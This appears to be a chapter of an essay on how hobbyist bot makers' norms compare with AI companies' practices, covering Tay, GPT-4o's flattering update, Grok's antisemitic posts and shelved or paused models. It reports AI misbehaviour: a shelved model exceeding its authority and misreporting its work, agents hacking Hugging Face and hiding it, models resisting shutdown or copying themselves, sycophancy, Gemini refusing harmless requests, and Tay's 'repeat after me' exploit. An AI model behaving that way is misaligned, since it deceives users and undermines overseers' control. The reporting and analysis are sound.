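Kazemi suggested to Autostraddle that Tay could have attached a note to its posts explaining how it had learned to write them. A word-chain bot could do this easily by storing where each pair of words came from. A language model has no such record, so the nearest substitute is a description of the whole dataset.

Even a simple description of a text collection depends on the method of measurement. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) measured toxic language in several training collections using a word list and a classifier, which counted a document as toxic if it found a single toxic sentence. In C4, whose makers had already used a word list to remove pages, the paper's word list flagged 0.01 per cent of documents as toxic and the classifier flagged 5.75 per cent. By the word list, the most toxic collection was peS2o, which consists of academic papers, presumably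 because scholars who study prejudice have to quote it.

Automatic selection can also pass on old mistakes. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024), a guide to building training collections, describes a toxicity classifier trained to reproduce the scores of Perspective, the Jigsaw system that had rated statements containing "black" or "deaf" as rude. The developers also consulted human annotators, but a classifier that imitates Perspective well will tend to repeat its errors.

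### Approved answers and what generality costs

A company can still know everything its assistant might say if it gives up most of what a language model can do. Exolymph interviewed Stanton, a writer who made bots for interactive stories and promised that a bot would never depart from "what we put in our spreadsheet". A business can handle customers' questions the same way if its staff write 300 answers, which they can read in an afternoon, and the program only chooses which one to send.

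A program that has prewritten answers to 300 questions could not have invented the discount that Air Canada's chatbot promised Jake Moffatt. But it can pick the wrong answer, such as replying to a message about a grandmother's death with a cheerful paragraph on seat upgrades. It also can't help a customer whose question isn't among the 300.

Many businesses prefer to compromise by instructing a language model to discuss only their products. This limits the subject but leaves the wording open, so an assistant restricted to air fares can still state a made-up fare.

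Even that limit is too strict for a general assistant. It has to help a pupil with *Huckleberry Finn* and a historian with the library's racist songs, and it will get requests that nobody at the company has imagined. No one can review every answer it might give, or read all the text it was trained on. Talkie's training set of 260 billion tokens is small by current standards, but one person reading day and night would need about 1,500 years to finish it. The notes from Short's workshop stressed the importance of testing a large space of possible outputs but, as Short admitted on emshort.blog, didn't suggest how to do it.

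## Testing, watching and pausing a bot

A maker who can't read everything a bot might post can still read a sample before anyone else does. In the Motherboard article that Rosenberg quotes, Kazemi said that Tay's creators should have "run a million iterations of it one day", skimmed as many as they could, and then redesigned the bot to remove whatever they didn't like.

A word filter can help the maker skim the drafts in a test. After release it can only block a post or let it through, but in a test it can also sort the drafts, so the maker can read those with doubtful words first and then a few hundred of the rest, picked at random.

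### What a sample can find

If one post in 200 has a fault, as with the dress jokes in Two Headlines, the chance that 1,000 random posts are all clean is 0.995 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.7 per cent. A maker who skimmed 1,000 drafts in an afternoon would almost certainly have seen the problem. Someone who noticed only half of the bad posts would still have had a 92 per cent chance of catching at least one.

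Rarer faults are much harder to find. This table compares Two Headlines, which posted about 14 jokes a day, with an imaginary chatbot that gives a billion answers a day.

| Fault rate | Chance that 1,000 samples include it | Two Headlines | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 99.3% | Every two weeks | 5 million a day |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | Every two years | 100,000 a day |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | Every 190 years | 1,000 a day |

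A one-in-a-million fault would probably never appear in a joke bot's output, but it would appear in the chatbot's about every minute and a half. Skimming a sample was therefore a good test for most hobbyists' bots, but a lab can't rely on it to find every fault its users will meet.

A clean sample is also weaker evidence than it seems. If a sample of 1,000 posts contains no fault, the maker can be about 95 per cent confident that the fault rate is below 3 in 1,000, because at that rate all 1,000 posts would be clean only about 5 per cent of the time. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in a million, the maker needs about 3 million clean posts, and a person or program has to judge them all.

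These figures hold only if the sample resembles what the bot will do in public. Two Headlines drew on the day's news, so a test in a week without an awards ceremony might have included no red-carpet headlines. A sample is even less reliable for reply bots, since trolls don't send random messages. Champandard warned in Popular Science that people could get most reply bots to post inflammatory things, and his warning applies however many ordinary conversations the maker has read. Labs deal with this partly by red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a model before its release.

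### Upkeep and apology

Dubbin kept working on Olivia Taters long after its release. In the passage Boing Boing quotes, Dubbin described adding a filter and then finding that the bot had produced something offensive that got past the filter. Most of the makers in the same article deleted offensive posts by hand, and Dubbin seemed to do it more often than the others.

Followers may see a post before the maker does and can delete it. Deletion also works only for a slow bot. Speaking of Tay, Dubbin was astonished that anyone would let a bot post "ten thousand times an hour". To keep up with that rate, three people would each have to read a post every second, day and night.

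O'Leary's guidelines on mewo2 advise makers to keep track of what their bots do and to be easy to contact. A contact address lets readers report faults the maker has missed, and O'Leary thought that just knowing a human was paying attention could reduce the hurt. O'Leary also warned that audiences often misunderstand what a bot is doing. A complaint may therefore get the cause wrong, but it can still show the maker how the bot looks to someone who has never seen the code.

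When Kazemi repaired Two Headlines in June 2015, he published the new code, apologised for the jokes, and asked people to contact him on Twitter or through a form if any of his bots misbehaved. He admitted he had been slow and hoped to be quicker next time. It was a good apology because he explained what the bot had done, whom it had hurt and what he had changed.

But he had wanted a fix for a long time and apparently left the bot running in the meantime. At one bad joke every two weeks, a six-month delay would have meant about 13 bad jokes. He could have paused the bot until the fix was ready, and the public would have missed only some jokes.

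### Taking a bot down

O'Leary advises makers to take down a bot they can't fix, "either temporarily or permanently". A temporary pause would make sense for a headline bot after a terrorist attack or an earthquake, when it might put a celebrity's name into a report of deaths. Documented cases of such pauses are hard to find, but they may not have been rare, since a maker who stopped a bot for a weekend would have left little trace except a gap in its posts.

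The evidence for permanent removal is better, though the best-known case, the Amsterdam bot that made the death threat, ended because the police asked. OpenNews' *Die Bot Die* discusses when, how and why a maker should kill a bot. Its author ran @MattWaitEbooks, which had addressed odd remarks to two media lawyers the author respected. The author worried that they would notice the photo without reading the name, and concluded that the risk was "not to the bot, but to me". This reason for killing a bot is selfish but useful, because whatever embarrasses the maker in such a case also confuses the recipient.

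Twitter's own decisions sometimes stopped or threatened bots, whether or not they had hurt anyone. It suspended Olivia Taters, most likely because of a change meant to stop spam bots, and Dubbin had to ask for the account back, according to IBTimes. When Twitter ended free access in 2023, the bots at risk included one that posted satellite pictures of the Earth and one that reported when military aircraft possibly carrying aid for Ukraine landed in Poland (Semafor's *Twitter killing free API will shut down world's favorites bots*).

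### Four ways for a lab to stop

A hobbyist's bot was usually one program behind one account, so switching it off was a single step. A lab has more choices:

- Pausing an account stops public posts, though the same model may keep working elsewhere.
- Withdrawing a feature turns off one thing the model does and leaves the rest.
- Rolling back a model replaces it with an earlier version, so users still have a service.
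- Cancelling a release keeps a finished model from the public.

Four cases from three companies illustrate them.

| Case | What stopped | How the problem came to light | Time in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini, February 2024 | Pictures of people | Public complaints | About three weeks |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o, April 2025 | One update | User feedback and staff monitoring | Four to five days |
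| xAI's Grok, July 2025 | Posts on X | Its public posts | 16 hours |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | The whole release | Internal tests | None |

Gemini had drawn historical figures with the wrong race. Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, reported that critics including Elon Musk were calling the company "woke". The next day Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice-president, explained the fault in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had adjusted the feature to show a range of people, which suits a request for football players, but had not allowed for requests where a range is plainly wrong. The model had also become too cautious over time and refused some harmless requests.

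A random sample might well have missed the historical pictures, even if the model got most of them wrong. If one request in 10,000 asks for a scene from a particular period, there is about a 90% chance that 1,000 random requests would include none, so a tester would have to think of asking for one.

Raghavan apologised and promised that Google would test the feature extensively before turning it back on. He also promised that Google would act whenever it found a problem, but he wouldn't promise that Gemini would never again produce something offensive. O'Leary similarly told makers that they would make mistakes and that what mattered was how they responded.

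### The update that flattered people

OpenAI did something close to what Kazemi recommended, but overruled the result. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes "vibe checks", in which experienced staff talk at length with each new model to catch problems that automated tests miss. Some staff said the new version of GPT-4o felt slightly off, but the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI released it, and later called this the wrong decision.

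The testers were more concerned about tone and style, and hadn't identified flattery as the problem. OpenAI's release checks included no test for flattery, and asking users whether they liked the model was a poor substitute because people often like being flattered. OpenAI had probably made the same mistake in training, where it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It thought that this and other changes had together weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

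Flattery is also harder to spot by skimming than a slur. A single encouraging answer may be reasonable, and the fault shows only when the model encourages nearly everything. OpenAI said the update also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. A tester might need to compare many answers with those from the previous version to notice the change.

The release began on Thursday 24 April, and by Sunday OpenAI had decided the model wasn't behaving as it should. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives along with the user's messages. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised that behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could block a launch even when the only evidence was testers' judgement. It also planned to let some volunteers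 try certain updates early.

### Grok's instructions

On 8 July 2025, Grok posted praise for Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologized and blamed an update containing "deprecated code" (Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*). That code was live for 16 hours, and Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* adds that people could still talk to Grok privately after its X account paused posting. X deleted some of the posts, but only several hours after they appeared (ARY News' *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* (2025)).

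According to the Grok account's explanation, which Willison (2025) reproduces, staff looked for the cause by running ablations, tests in which researchers remove parts of a system to see whether its behaviour changes. The lines they blamed told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, to reply "just like a human", and not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. If a conversation already contained hate speech, reflecting its tone meant adding more. Kazemi is unlikely to have written the line about replying like a human, because he made his bots seem alien so that they would hurt people less.

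Written instructions are easier to fix than training. xAI could delete a few lines, much as a hobbyist would edit a template, while OpenAI had to return to an older model to remove the flattery completely. xAI said it had also restructured the whole system, according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*. The company did not apologize publicly until the weekend, three or four days after the posts.

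### A release that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before the public had used it. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026 to carry out more complex tasks without human help. Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said that the model was less lazy than before but fell short on staying within its authority and on telling users what work it had done. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) adds that the model did not check back for further directions.

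OpenAI had promised after the flattery episode to block launches over problems of behaviour, and it did so here because of the model's deception. Outsiders can't tell how bad the model was, because OpenAI gave no figures with these statements. According to Mowshowitz's newsletter, a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so the cancellation probably delayed the company by weeks rather than years.

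OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra resembles Higgins's decision to drop the songbook bot. But Higgins never built his bot, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra exists and OpenAI could still use it internally. Jain said that OpenAI also wants development inside the company to be safe, but has "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. An unreleased model can still affect outsiders if it has access to the internet. The Milwaukee Sun mentions an experimental OpenAI model that got into the database of Australia's health system.

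### Why pausing is harder for a lab

A hobbyist who switched off a joke bot usually lost no income. A company that withdraws a model may lose subscriptions and customers to competitors, which gives it a reason to wait for better evidence of harm. It is difficult to say how often companies do this, because they seldom announce the pauses they decide against. A company may still cancel a model despite commercial pressure, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its developer conference, where it has often introduced products.

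Users may also depend on the service. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's audience in spring 2025 at 500 million people a week, and the company had realised that many asked it for deeply personal advice. Switching everything off would have left some of them without help they relied on. But their dependence also made the flattery more dangerous, which was a reason to act fast. A rollback is a sensible compromise if the older version is safe. This needs checking, because *Nothing, Forever* produced the routine about transgender people after its creators fell back on an older model.

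A developer can't roll back copies of a model that other people have downloaded. The commentator Roetzer, quoted by the Marketing AI Institute, said of the flattering update, "If this was an open source model, you can't roll these things back." The developer can publish a corrected version and ask people to use it, but those who prefer the old one can keep it. Moonshot, for example, can't recall Kimi K3.1 Pro if somebody finds a serious fault in it. For such a model, testing before release has to catch most of the faults that a company running a chatbot on its own servers could find and fix later.

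### A rule that models must accept shutdown

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct that forbids its own models from resisting correction or shutdown. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) reports that a model must also communicate in ways people can understand and treat any breach of the code as a failure, so a model that broke a rule to finish its task would have failed. The 37-page draft should guide Microsoft's models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The company asked for six weeks of public comment before using the code in training.

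Nobody needed such a rule for Two Headlines, which could not respond to being switched off. An AI agent might work around a shutdown that would keep it from finishing a task. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, gave a recent example of agents escaping control, in which about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and at times tried to hide what they had done.

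Training can make a model likely to accept shutdown, but can't guarantee it. A company also needs a way to stop the model without the model's cooperation, such as cutting power to the computers it runs on. That might not be enough if the model had copied itself to other computers, a risk hobbyists didn't face with template bots.

Some people would say that shutting down a model also differs morally from shutting down a bot. Microsoft rejects this. It asserts in the draft that its AI is not conscious, and it dismisses the idea that models might deserve welfare. On that view, shutting down a model is no more troubling than shutting down Two Headlines. Anthropic says it is "deeply uncertain" whether Claude can have moral status, so it can't dismiss the question as easily.

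The rule also doesn't specify when Microsoft should shut a model down. O'Leary advised makers to watch their bots and take down any they couldn't fix. A model that never resists shutdown will still go on doing harm if nobody at the company is watching it or willing to stop it.

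## Tay and the contact between bot makers and companies

Microsoft's draft code and O'Leary's guidelines both assume that somebody must be able to stop a misbehaving program. This doesn't show that anyone at Microsoft has read O'Leary, because a company could come to share a norm with the bot makers in three ways.

| Route | How the company got the norm | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
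| Descent | People, code or texts brought it from the bot makers | A citation, a copied word list, or a bot maker on the staff |
| Common source | Both took it from elsewhere, such as comedy, platform moderation or research ethics | An older source that both of them used |
| Independent discovery | The company learned it from its own failure | A record of the failure, followed by the rule |

The routes can combine. A company that has just failed may go looking for advice and copy a rule from a hobbyist's blog.

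If a norm is obvious, finding it at a company is weak evidence that the company got it from the bot makers. Suppose 95 per cent of companies that had read the bot makers would tell users they were talking to a bot, and 80 per cent of other companies would too. Someone who initially put the chance of descent at 50 per cent should then raise it to only 54 per cent on finding such a rule (95 ÷ 175). An unusual detail is much better evidence. Kazemi's list blocks slurs but allows ordinary swearing. If 30 per cent of companies that knew his list had a filter that did the same, but only 3 per cent of other companies did, finding such a filter would raise the estimate from 50 to 91 per cent (30 ÷ 33).

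### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Tay is a useful case for studying contact between bot makers and companies, because a large company failed at something hobbyists had practised for years, and the hobbyists said so in public. Vanian (2016), in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, reports that Microsoft's research arm and its search engine unit, Bing, unveiled the bot on 23 March 2016. They had built it to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, explained in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) that the company already had a chatbot in China, XiaoIce, with some 40 million users. Microsoft wondered whether a similar chatbot would be as popular in a very different culture.

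Tay learned from the people it talked to. According to Schlesinger and colleagues, it added their conversations to a growing database and drew on it for answers. What one person typed could therefore appear, whole or in part, in a reply to someone else. Strangers were writing Tay's source text while it was running, and Microsoft advertised this as a selling point. The Future of Life Institute's *Tay the racist chatbot* (2016) quotes the tagline "The more you talk the smarter Tay gets."

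Users soon found a quicker way to make Tay post something vile. If they wrote "repeat after me", it posted whatever they typed next. Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)* notes that the public doesn't know whether Microsoft built this function in or Tay picked it up some other way.

Tay's "repeat after me" function doesn't account for all of its offensive tweets. When somebody asked Tay whether the Holocaust had happened, it answered, "It was made up." It also insulted the game developer Zoë Quinn, a main target of the GamerGate harassment campaign. Reason (2016) pointed out that Tay reused racist remarks when it answered other people, so a troll's remarks could reach someone who had never encountered the troll.

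According to The Hustle's *Why, though?*, Tay posted more than 96,000 times in about 16 hours, or about 100 times a minute. Parrish's @everyword took more than six years to post a similar number. Reading all of Tay's posts at three seconds each would take 80 hours, so five people reading without a break could have kept up, and Microsoft could easily have paid them to do so, at least for the first day.

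Microsoft started deleting Tay's posts while the bot was still running. Abby Ohlheiser of *The Washington Post* suspected that staff had also begun to write or edit some of its replies, because Tay sent several people almost the same sentence condemning GamerGate. Microsoft then took Tay offline and blamed a "coordinated effort" by users, though a writer for *Reason* doubted that trolls would have needed to coordinate.

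Lee apologised on the Friday. He wrote that Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack", without describing the attack. He took full responsibility for not foreseeing it. O'Leary would have wanted him to take responsibility for the posts as well. Lee added that the posts didn't represent Microsoft, much as Higgins said that a bot is not its maker.

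He also promised to bring Tay back only when Microsoft was confident it could better anticipate malicious intent. Tay came back online by accident within a week and, according to the Prindle Institute, posted about drug use before Microsoft took it down again.

### The bot makers' verdict

The journalist Sarah Jeong published "How to Make a Bot That Isn't Racist" on Motherboard, Vice's technology site, on the day of Lee's apology. On VICE's *TayandYou* coverage page, its subtitle is "What Microsoft could have learned from veteran botmakers on Twitter." Jeong interviewed Kazemi, Dubbin, Higgins and thricedotted, who mostly recommended the community's usual norms.

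The bot makers also thought Microsoft had behaved badly. In a passage Rosenberg quotes, Dubbin told Jeong that Tay's decline felt like "an unethical event" to bot makers. Kazemi said that thinking through the consequences should "go to the core of your design". It seemed to thricedotted that Microsoft had put in no safeguards at all, and Boing Boing (2016) accused the company of neglecting even the most basic of the well-known precautions.

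Lee contradicted this, writing that Microsoft had done "a lot of filtering", run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested Tay under various conditions. Both sides may be partly right. Lee described the stress tests as meant to make talking to Tay "a positive experience", which sounds more like testing with friendly users than with people trying to break it. The filters also let through slurs that wordfilter would have blocked. Filtering was not new to Microsoft. Model View Culture's *Artificial Intelligence and the Virtual/IRL Divide* reports that XiaoIce's team had installed measures to screen out objectionable material.

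The hobbyists' methods would have prevented only some of the damage. Kazemi's list would have blocked slurs even after "repeat after me", because it checks what a bot is about to post, whatever the source of the words. But it would have allowed "It was made up", because each word is harmless on its own.

A million test runs would have helped less than Kazemi implied. Reply bots are usually hard to test without trolls, and Tay also kept learning, so after a few hours in public it was no longer quite the program anyone had tested.

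The best reply to the bot makers is that a system like Tay is harder to secure than a bot that only posts. Parrish, most of whose bots weren't interactive, largely agreed. But thricedotted told Autostraddle that people who use machine learning still have to "engineer the shape of the intended interactions".

One of the fixes in MIT Technology Review, stopping Tay from posting anything based on newly learned material, would have narrowed the gap. Microsoft could have collected each day's conversations, filtered them overnight and tested the result before Tay used any of it. Tay would have learned a day late, but that hardly matters for a bot that tells jokes to students. It would still have needed a filter for "repeat after me" requests.

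The two sides also disagreed about where to make mistakes. Kazemi wanted to iterate in private, while Lee wrote that doing AI right means iterating "with many people and often in public forums". People who defended Tay as research annoyed thricedotted, who told Autostraddle that nobody needed a bot to find out that the internet contains hate speech. Parrish replied to the same defence that research ethics was an established field, and that other researchers had long known the danger of hurting people for the sake of science. She was describing a norm from research ethics, so if Microsoft had applied it to Tay, the company and the bot makers would most likely both have taken it from that field.

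### Three gatherings in 2016

People from Microsoft had heard relevant warnings two months before Tay. One session at the Social Computing Symposium in January 2016 dealt with software that its designers give a personality. Microsoft Research's *Social Computing Symposium 2016* (2016) describes the session's theme as the ethical issues that arise when the impression of a personality inevitably diverges from reality. According to Marks's notes in *Social Computing Symposium*, Judith Donath, a scholar of online society, talked about cute machines that want people to trust them, and Suresh Venkat, a computer scientist, warned that nobody can inspect a learned algorithm to see how it reached a decision. Lili Cheng, who later announced Microsoft's bot guidelines, took part in the discussion.

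The symposium shows that such ideas could reach Microsoft through academics, with no hobbyist involved. It also shows that a warning may have little effect, since Microsoft heard one and still released a bot with the personality of a teenage girl.

In September, companies that made bots met in Austin for the Talkabot conference. The speakers listed in Whole Lotta Nothing's *Part 2* (2016) came from firms such as Facebook, Kik and Quartz, and included none of the makers in Jeong's article. Some wanted the opposite of what Kazemi had recommended. Esther Crawford had made a bot meant to seem like a real person telling her life story. On the second day, described in Whole Lotta Nothing's *Part 3*, the speech-recognition developer Andy Mauro wished that messaging platforms would let bots start conversations.

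Other speakers had reached the hobbyists' conclusions for commercial reasons. Christian Brucculeri, who made bots for large brands, said his clients feared making the news because a bot had said something terrible. Amir Shevat of Slack said that only 2 per cent of apps passed the company's review the first time, and that some failed because they spammed users by direct message or email. Kazemi's etiquette was partly a way to avoid a ban from Twitter, so platforms' rules against spam are a plausible common source of the norm against unwanted contact.

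To the attendee who took the notes, it felt like the first time bot authors could talk to one another, though there had already been three Bot Summits, the latest only five months earlier. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that the commercial bot makers hardly knew the artistic ones existed. Robert Hoffer of SmarterChild, who also attended, complained that people keep forgetting earlier technology.

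Botness, a two-day gathering at New York University on 4 and 5 November, is the most likely place for bot makers and companies to have met directly. Its organisers promised "bots for work and play", and Microsoft Research put recordings of the talks online. The speakers included Bliss (2016, *Ignite Talks*) from Microsoft and Newton (2016, *Creating Great Bots*) from the messaging company Kik. Shiffman (2016, *Lightning Talks*), who taught programming to artists at the university, was probably the speaker closest to the hobbyists.

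Microsoft Research's *Creating Great Bots* (2016) includes 18 recordings from the event, with titles such as "Brand Bots" and "How bots can make money". None of the titles names Kazemi, Parrish, Dubbin, Higgins or thricedotted, but the panels' titles don't name their speakers, and any of the five could have been in the audience. Botness gave the two groups an opportunity to meet, but that doesn't show that a norm passed between them.

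The botifesto is better evidence of personal contact. Parrish was a co-author, as was danah boyd, who worked at Microsoft Research and had founded Data & Society. It came out a month before Microsoft released Tay, but its advice about bots apparently didn't reach the people who built Tay, or didn't persuade them.

### Microsoft's ten guidelines

Microsoft (2018) announced ten guidelines for "responsible conversational AI" on 14 November 2018. They were mainly for businesses that wanted a chatbot to serve customers. This table pairs each one with the closest idea among the bot makers.

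| Microsoft's guideline | Closest hobbyist idea |
|---|---|
| State the bot's purpose, and take special care if the stakes are high | Weigh benefits against harm before release |
| Tell people they are dealing with a bot | Make bots that don't seem human |
| Hand over to a person when the bot is out of its depth | Make the maker easy to reach |
| Respect cultural norms and prevent misuse | Block slurs and expect trolls |
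| Make the bot reliable | Watch the bot and fix it |
| Treat people fairly | Ask who gets to be in the audience |
| Respect privacy | Ask whose secrets a bot reveals |
| Keep data secure | None |
| Make the bot accessible | None |
| Accept responsibility | The maker answers for the output |

Several of the similarities between the bot makers' norms and Microsoft's are loose. When a chatbot passes a customer to a human agent, the customer gets help at once, whereas hobbyists gave a contact address mostly so that people could complain. Kazemi told Autostraddle that makers should ask how a disabled person would feel on seeing their work, but he was thinking of hurtful jokes, while Microsoft was concerned with people who use assistive technology.

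The views on responsibility match much more closely. Higgins could have agreed with a summary in Dynamics Consultants' *Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, which holds developers responsible for whatever a bot does, at least until bots can accept responsibility themselves, which it predicts will take many years.

None of the ten headings covers asking people before contacting them, punching up, or taking a bot down. The first two omissions make sense because customers usually start the conversation with a service bot and don't expect it to tell jokes. The third is more surprising because Microsoft had taken Tay down twice.

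The reasons also differ. Cheng called a company's bot "an extension of your brand", while Richardson had called a bot an extension of its maker's will. Cheng worried that customers who stop trusting the bot may stop trusting the company, and so gave cautious advice, such as keeping a pizza-ordering bot away from race, gender, religion and politics. That is sensible for a pizza-ordering bot, but avoiding the same subjects had worked badly for Zo, which offered to talk about anything.

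Cheng attributed the guidelines to work across the company, to customers and partners, and to experience with Microsoft's assistant Cortana and with Zo. Cheng named no bot makers, but that is only weak evidence against the idea that the guidelines came from bot makers' norms, because the announcement doesn't mention Tay either, and Tay must have influenced them. Better evidence is that almost any careful company would have written most of the ten guidelines after a failure like Tay. They probably came mostly from Microsoft's own experience, and partly from older ideas about privacy, security and accessibility. A year later, Microsoft's *Building responsible and trustworthy conversational AI* (2019) described how the company had applied them internally.

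### Citations, careers and copied lists

The best evidence that the bot makers' writing reached a company is the paper by Schlesinger and two colleagues, one of whom, Kenton O'Hara, worked at Microsoft Research in Cambridge, England. It cites Jeong's article and Kazemi's wordfilter, which they looked up within a week of each other in May 2017. The paper appeared in April 2018, seven months before the guidelines.

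The paper drew on these texts, but mainly as a warning. It cited Jeong's article for the bot makers' disbelief that Microsoft had apparently not used a blocklist, then devoted a section to the problems with blocklists. The makers had told Jeong much more. For example, thricedotted's complaint about unvetted data was close to the paper's own argument that chatbots need better databases. Someone who knew the bot makers only from that passage would think they had invented a crude word filter and had little else to offer.

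The paper comes from the field of human-computer interaction. A citation in a lab's safety research would be stronger evidence, but there is no well-known example. Neff and Nagy (2016) took a different direction in *Talking to Bots*, using Tay to re-examine theories of agency by asking how users saw the bot's personality and actions.

It is unclear whether any of the makers Jeong interviewed later worked for or advised a lab. The most plausible candidate is thricedotted, who was studying natural language processing, but that is no evidence that it happened. At the end of 2019, Kazemi described himself as a Mozilla Fellow who wrote open-source social media software and a history blog.

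Microsoft did bring in some bot makers, but they were commercial developers. The day it announced the guidelines, it also announced a deal to buy XOXCO, an Austin firm that had made Botkit, a set of tools for building bots (Packt Hub covered both announcements). Ben Brown, who ran Botkit, had organised Talkabot. In the O'Reilly podcast *Ben Brown on bot tools*, Brown praised the bot community as collegial and said IBM and Microsoft had contributed to Botkit. By "community" he seems to have meant people who built bots for a living.

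Code is the hardest of these routes to trace, because anyone may copy Kazemi's list and a programmer can paste its 70 words into a project without noting the source. Shutterstock's list is the one that demonstrably entered machine learning, through C4. If a lab's list ever leaks and it blocks "homogenous" but allows "fuck", that unusual combination would suggest it came from Kazemi's.

The clearest later use of Kazemi's list is outside the labs, in the IFTAS collection for moderators, where it appears under his name. The collection also includes Shutterstock's list, a list of slurs from the social network Bluesky, and a guide by Ofcom, the British broadcasting regulator, to what the public finds offensive. One use IFTAS suggests is checking the usernames of new accounts, where a false positive means a short wait for approval. IFTAS also warns that a filter can't distinguish calling someone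 a slur from reporting that a stranger shouted one in the street. This matters little for a joke bot, but on a social network the person reporting the slur may be asking for help.

### How the community's memory thinned

In 2013 Dubbin described Twitter's bots in the *New Yorker* as an "open-access laboratory for creative programming", where bad techniques would become compost for better ones. This sounded innocent by the time The Ringer (2018) quoted it, because dealers were selling automated accounts in bulk for a few pennies each. When Twitter looked for accounts with incomplete profiles, the dealers added pictures and biographies.

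The word "bot" had changed its meaning. Kazemi recalled that in 2015 start-ups had to mention bots to investors to raise millions. After the American election of 2016, people used "bot" for anyone whose politics they disliked, and critics called David Hogg, a survivor of a school shooting, a "paid bot". A company looking for advice on AI in those years had little reason to seek out people who called themselves bot makers.

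Twitter's new terms in 2023 did more direct damage. They limited each application to 1,500 free posts a month, which would have been just enough for @everyword, which posted every half hour. But Cheap Bots Done Quick posted for a great many bots through a single application. When it closed that year, beginners lost the place where Buckenham's warning had introduced them to the rules.

Some makers moved to botsin.space, a server for bots on the independent network Mastodon. Its operator stopped accepting new posts in December 2024.
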